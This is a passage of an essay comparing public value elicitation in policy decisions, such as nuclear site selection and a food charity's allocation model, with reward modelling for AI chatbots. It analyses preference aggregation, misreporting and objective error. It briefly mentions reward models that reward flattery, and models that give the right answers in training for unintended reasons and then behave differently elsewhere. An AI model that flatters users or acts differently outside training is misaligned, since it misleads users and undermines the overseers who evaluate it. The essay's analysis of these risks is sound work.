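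In the second row, B gets the higher score although most raters usually prefer A, because only A's supporters waver. The reward model does not distinguish raters who waver because they are torn from those who waver because they are indifferent. B's higher score would be reasonable if people wavered only when they didn't care much, but the kidney participants wavered more when they found a decision hard, and a hard decision can matter a great deal to someone.

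In the third row, A's supporters can gain influence by picking A every time, which is like the finance group claiming a weight of 1.0 in the dam example. No single choice looks suspicious, because each one matches what the rater usually prefers.

The fitted scores also depend on which answers people compare, and the developer chooses those answers. Suppose that 60 percent of raters always rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 percent always rank them B, C, A. With equal numbers of comparisons between each pair, the fitted scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. The model then predicts that 58 percent of people will prefer B to A, though only 40 percent do. Without C, A would score higher than B. The Borda rule has the same problem, since B wins more of its comparisons overall.

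Workload also affects how much each person's values count. If a developer pools all the comparisons, someone who reviews 20 prompts counts four times as much as someone who reviews five.

WeBuildAI avoided some of these problems by fitting a separate model for each person, but this requires many answers from everyone. Its forerunner, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), suggests that when people answer only a few questions, one can assume that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's model also draws on other people's answers. However, if a person has unusual values and gives few answers, her model will be closer to the average than her actual values are.

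Researchers are now studying this hidden voting more directly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reuses the food-rescue and kidney data in its experiments. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that reward models can also pick up accidental patterns in the data, such as a preference for flattery. They translate a reward model into readable criteria, which could show what the model rewards. Finding out whose preferences it favoured would still require the raters' separate answers.

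### Six lessons from public decisions

Agreeing on objectives before weights worked at the food charity. Stakeholders supplied the factors, and all the groups' models favoured shorter distances and needier recipients, so people disagreed mainly about how to balance them. OpenAI started with finished answers, so its participants could judge erotica without considering children's safety, a limitation OpenAI mentions. Asking first what could go right or wrong would have raised both concerns.

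The range behind a weight is harder to state for an AI system's values. The charity's weight on travel time referred to a range from no travel to an hour or more, so people could tell what the weight meant, but a rule that honesty matters more than kindness has no such range. Developers can instead ask about particular cases, such as whether a chatbot should upset a grieving user to correct a trivial mistake or only to correct a dangerous one.

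Keeping each group's model visible was useful in Pittsburgh. One staff member discovered that volunteers minded driving less than she had assumed. A volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty, which is a reasonable response to accurate information. Developers who pool comparisons can keep each group's model visible only if they record who made each comparison.

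The food charity's participants set the scaling constants themselves, whereas at OpenAI the company's reviewers make the final judgement. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. That is a normal aim for a business, but it gives the reviewers an interest in the answer that participants may not share.

Neither project reported how its conclusions would change if some people's views had more weight. The food charity's researchers could have repeated their analysis of 1,760 donations with equal votes for every group. A developer could likewise fit several reward models, each giving different groups more influence, and list the prompts on which the preferred answer changes, since the choice of weights needs public justification for those prompts.

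Lee and colleagues were less worried about misreporting. They argued that it is "virtually impossible" for an individual to benefit from it, because each model affects many unpredictable decisions, though they wanted to test this in practice. But they overlooked incentives that stay the same across decisions. For example, the manager of a large food pantry would gain on average by claiming that large organisations deserve priority, whatever donations arrive. None of this evidence shows how often people would misreport, but assuming that they won't would be risky.

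### Where the comparison fails

The Department of Energy's analysts had five sites and could check every score, but an AI system meets situations that nobody listed when people gave their values. OpenAI concedes that training can't cover every case, and that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. The toaster family noticed their omission in the shop, before buying anything, but sensitivity analysis won't reveal an objective that everyone forgot.

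Errors in the objective also matter more when a system searches through many possible actions. Suppose that five sites are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the site with the highest score will look about 1.2 points better than it is. If a system picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good actions, with errors of the same size, its choice will look about 3.2 points better than it is. An objective that is accurate enough to rank a shortlist may therefore be too inaccurate for an open-ended search.

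The analysts also gave advice that officials could ignore. Energy Secretary Herrington picked the site that ranked last, and a dispatcher in Pittsburgh could reject the algorithm's top recommendation because she knew that another pantry loved peaches. An AI agent may act before anyone reviews its choice. OpenAI partly addresses this by not giving its models a broad shared objective. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that it doesn't want models to pursue this on their own. They should follow a ranked set of rules and instructions, and consider whether an action is reversible. This limits the damage from a badly measured objective, but people's values still affect what the rules permit and how a model interprets them.

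Another difference is that nobody can read an AI system's values from a formula. Nirex's opponents could find the 1.3 percent weight on local experience and argue about it. A reward model has no explicit weight like that, and the chatbot trained on it may not have learned exactly what it rewards. The public would therefore learn less about an AI system from published elicited weights than it learned about Sellafield.

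The comparison can also make the AI problem look harder than it is. A river has one water level, so the anglers and the finance official have to share it. A chatbot can be blunt with one user and gentle with another, without either having to compromise. OpenAI lets users and developers change many of its defaults for this reason. People need to agree mainly when an answer affects someone other than the user, as with targeted political persuasion. A company can also revise a default within months, which is impossible with a sealed repository.

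A chatbot talks to the people whose values its developers want to measure. If people form many of their preferences while answering questions, as Slovic argued, a chatbot that millions of people consult every day may help form the preferences its developers later elicit. Greater agreement with the chatbot could mean that it had learned what people value, or that people had picked up its views. To tell which, developers would need to compare regular users with similar people who rarely use it, ideally using data from before it became popular.
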